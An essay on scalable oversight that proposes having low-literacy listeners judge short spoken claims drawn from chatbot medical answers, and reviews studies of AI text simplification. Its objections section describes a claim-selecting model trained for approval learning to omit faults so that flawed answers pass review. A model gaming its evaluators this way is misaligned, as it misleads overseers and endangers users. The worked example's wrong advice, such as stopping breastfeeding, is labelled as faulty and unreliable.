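Some evaluators can read short, simple text, which AI models can now produce cheaply. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. The team had GPT-4 rewrite an Italian hospital letter in plain language and tested 341 adults on its contents. The typical score was 4 out of 5 with the rewritten letter and 2 with the original. Among people with no healthcare background, the scores were 3.5 and 1.

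The new letter was only 23 words shorter, and the two versions scored nearly the same on a standard Italian readability formula. The improvement must have come mostly from explaining terms and better organisation, so a developer who used such a formula to choose between rewrites could easily discard the best one.

The study has some weaknesses. It assigned letters by whether a participant's age was odd or even, which isn't proper random assignment, though this seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. All participants had volunteered through social media, and a quarter dropped out before finishing the comprehension questions. Education predicted comprehension among those who read the AI letter but not among those who read the original, so rewriting may help people with little schooling less than it helps others.

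A larger trial at Google had more modest results. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to original or simplified passages on six subjects. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%, where guessing would give 20%. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical passages.

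People also became more confident, including on biology and literature, where the researchers reported no clear gain in accuracy. An evaluator who gains confidence this way may approve more answers without understanding them any better. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, a 2026 study of material about insomnia and nicotine dependence, found that simplification made people feel they understood the material better, and calls for tests of actual knowledge.

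*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found little room for improvement among its 803 participants, more than four-fifths of whom had a degree. They scored 5.61 out of 7 with the original report and 5.78 with a simplified one.

In these trials, rewriting helped most where people had understood the original poorly. That is promising for evaluators with low literacy, but none of the three comprehension trials set out to recruit them. Only about 3% of the people in the Google trial had left school without a diploma or declined to say. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned randomised trials with real patients, which may come closer to testing this group.

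### One medical answer, redesigned

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot what to do for a two-year-old with diarrhoea. It replies with 350 words in about 25 sentences. Most of the advice is sound, but the answer has five faults. It assumes the family has a fridge, wrongly promises free tablets, insults mothers, tells them to stop breastfeeding, and leaves out the warning to get medical help if the child's stools contain blood.

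In the redesigned task, an AI model turns the answer into five short claims. The listener hears a recording of each claim in their own language, followed by a question about it. They tap "yes", "no" or "don't know" and hear their choice repeated. A replay button stays on the screen.

| Spoken claim | Question | What a "no" could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mix six level teaspoons of sugar and half a level teaspoon of salt into one litre of clean water. | Could you make this at home? | Missing ingredients or confusing measures |
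| Keep what is left in the fridge and use it within a day. | Could you do this at home? | The family has no fridge |
| The village health worker gives out zinc tablets free of charge. | Is this true where you live? | The tablets cost money or aren't available |
| Children get diarrhoea because their mothers are careless. | Would it be polite to tell a mother this? | The answer is insulting |
| Stop breastfeeding until the diarrhoea ends. | Would you feel safe doing this? | Perhaps nothing, since some listeners may believe it |

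A final question checks whether the listener understood the advice: "In this advice, should mothers give more breast milk, the same, or none?" The correct reply is "none" because the advice says so, even though the advice is wrong. Pictures can show the three options. If a listener gets the question wrong, the app plays the claim again before it accepts a vote.

The claims and questions come to 114 words in English, including a sentence to introduce the mother's problem. Reading them aloud at a slow 120 words a minute takes 57 seconds. Replaying every claim once adds about 28 seconds, choosing six replies at five seconds each adds 30, and repeating the choices aloud adds about 12. The whole task takes a little over two minutes.

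| Version | Time | Faults the evaluator could catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, average reader | 1.5 minutes to read | All five, if they read to the end and know the subject | Reading speed tested; catching faults inferred |
| Written, reader at Level 1 | At least 2.5 minutes to read | Those in the sentences they understand, perhaps 20 of the 25 | Speed and accuracy tested on short single sentences; the rest inferred |
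| Whole answer read aloud | 2.9 minutes to hear | Those they recognise and still remember at the end | Inferred |
| Five spoken claims | 2.1 minutes, including replies | Fridge, tablets and insult; perhaps breastfeeding; not the missing warning | Speech, replay and tapping tested in surveys; the combination inferred |

The spoken claims don't save much time, and beginners would take considerably longer on the first few answers. The benefit is probably that listeners judge each claim separately. A listener with no fridge has to say whether they could use one, a point they could overlook when reading two long answers and choosing between them.

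At the rate Karya's workers earned, three listeners would cost about 13 rupees per answer. Writing, translating and recording the claims would cost extra, and so would a specialist's time.

The questions need careful wording, because "yes" always means that nothing is wrong, and some people agree by default. Suppose 30% of listeners say yes to everything, while the rest object to 80% of faulty claims and 10% of sound ones. If the company reviews an answer whenever at least one of three listeners objects to a claim, it reviews 91% of faulty claims but also about two-thirds of faultless answers. If it requires two objections to the same claim, it reviews only about 7% of faultless answers but misses 41% of faulty claims.

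Asking some listeners the reverse question, such as "Would this be hard to do at home?", would show which listeners always say yes. A company could then give those listeners' votes less weight and accept the stricter rule.

### What to ask listeners and what to ask specialists

People with low literacy can judge well whether they could follow advice with the money, tools and time they have. They also know whether an answer is respectful and whether a claim about a local clinic, price or custom is true. Some can check numbers too, since one in five adults with low literacy reaches Level 2 in numeracy, according to the OECD.

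The Indian project gives some evidence that local judgement is hard to replace. When comparing answers, workers and an AI judge (GPT-4) agreed less about cultural questions than about health and money (kappa of 0.44 versus 0.55). The same was true when they judged single answers (0.24 versus 0.37). The workers' agreement with one another on single answers barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.47, so the cultural questions weren't simply harder for everyone. Newer models probably know more about Indian customs than GPT-4 did, so the gap may be smaller now.

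The workers also seemed more willing to reject both answers when both were bad. When the workers judged that both answers contained invented facts, they still chose a winner 53% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. This comparison favours the workers, because their own judgements decided which answers counted as containing invented facts.

A specialist should check doses, diagnoses, drug interactions and legal rights, and look for anything the answer should have mentioned but didn't. Asking listeners whether a dose is correct would mostly measure how much they trust the voice. When listeners choose "don't know", the app can pass the claim to a specialist, so that reply should be as easy to give as the others, and listeners should be paid the same for it.

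The division isn't perfect, because a question about use can reveal a medical error. For example, a listener may refuse advice to stop breastfeeding because a nurse once told her to continue. Her refusal is a good reason to consult a specialist, but the advice could be unsafe even if another listener accepted it.

Some material may be unsuitable for listeners in general. Watts and colleagues had an AI model judge toxic outputs because they had ethical concerns about showing them to Karya's workers. Recorded abuse could be worse than printed abuse, since a listener can't glance at it and look away.

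### Objections

Simplifying can change what a text means. The Google system scored each rewrite for missing, added and distorted claims, and its developers ran 824 rounds of revision. Yet in the passage where simplification helped readers most, the rewrite changed the description of a lung disease from "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common". Doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it. The rewrite also grew from 90 words to 115 because it explains terms. Five short claims leave no room for explanations, so they will probably lose more of the meaning.

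A qualification that would change what someone does should be a separate claim, such as "Do not give these tablets to a baby under six months". Developers can also test whether the claims keep the meaning of the original answer. *Developing a protocol for adapting multimedia patient-reported outcomes measures* (Long, Beres and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to turn a written questionnaire into sound and pictures, then have people who had never seen the original turn it back into text. The researchers would compare the two texts and correct any differences. Similarly, a health worker could listen to the five claims and write down what a mother should do, and a specialist could compare that with the chatbot's answer. The paper reports no results, but translators of questionnaires have long used a similar check.

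A more serious objection is that this design deliberately shows evaluators only part of an answer, and whoever selects the claims controls which part they can judge. If a company trains the selecting model to win approval, the model could learn to leave out the fridge and the insult, and listeners would approve the answer without hearing about either. The company should therefore use a separate model to select claims and never reward it for approvals.

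It can also have listeners judge every sentence in a random sample of answers, instead of only the five claims the model chooses. Five listeners who each judge five of the 25 sentences would cover the whole text. Three judgements of every sentence would take 15 listeners and about 32 minutes of work in total, which would cost 63 rupees at Karya's rate. That is too much for every answer, but it would show whether the usual five claims leave out the faults.

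Even then, nobody would notice that the warning about blood is missing, because each listener judges only what they hear. Splitting a text can also separate two statements that contradict each other. A specialist or an AI judge who reads the whole answer could catch both problems. Listeners could help if the app played them the whole answer and then described a situation: "The child now has blood in the stools. After this advice, what would you do?" If most would carry on with the sugar and salt drink at home, the answer has failed, even if every sentence in it is true. Someone still has to think of asking about blood, and a list of danger signs drawn up by doctors would be the obvious place to start.

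Speech doesn't necessarily remove the preference for long answers either. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) had AI models compare spoken versions of chatbot answers that people had originally rated as ties, using pairs in which one answer was at least five tokens longer. Every model preferred the longer answer significantly more often. Most also tended to favour the answer played first.

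Those judges were machines, and human listeners may have less patience with padding because they can't skim a recording. The Indian workers, who read the answers, chose the longer one slightly more often than chance and preferred it a little more strongly than GPT-4 did.

A listener who hears five claims of similar length can't tell whether the original answer had 100 words or 500. That should remove length as a cue, although a longer answer still gives the selecting model more good claims to choose from. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by preparing plain and padded versions of the same answers, then playing the full recordings to some listeners and only the claims to others. If listeners prefer the padded version only when they hear the full recordings, the redesign has removed the bias.
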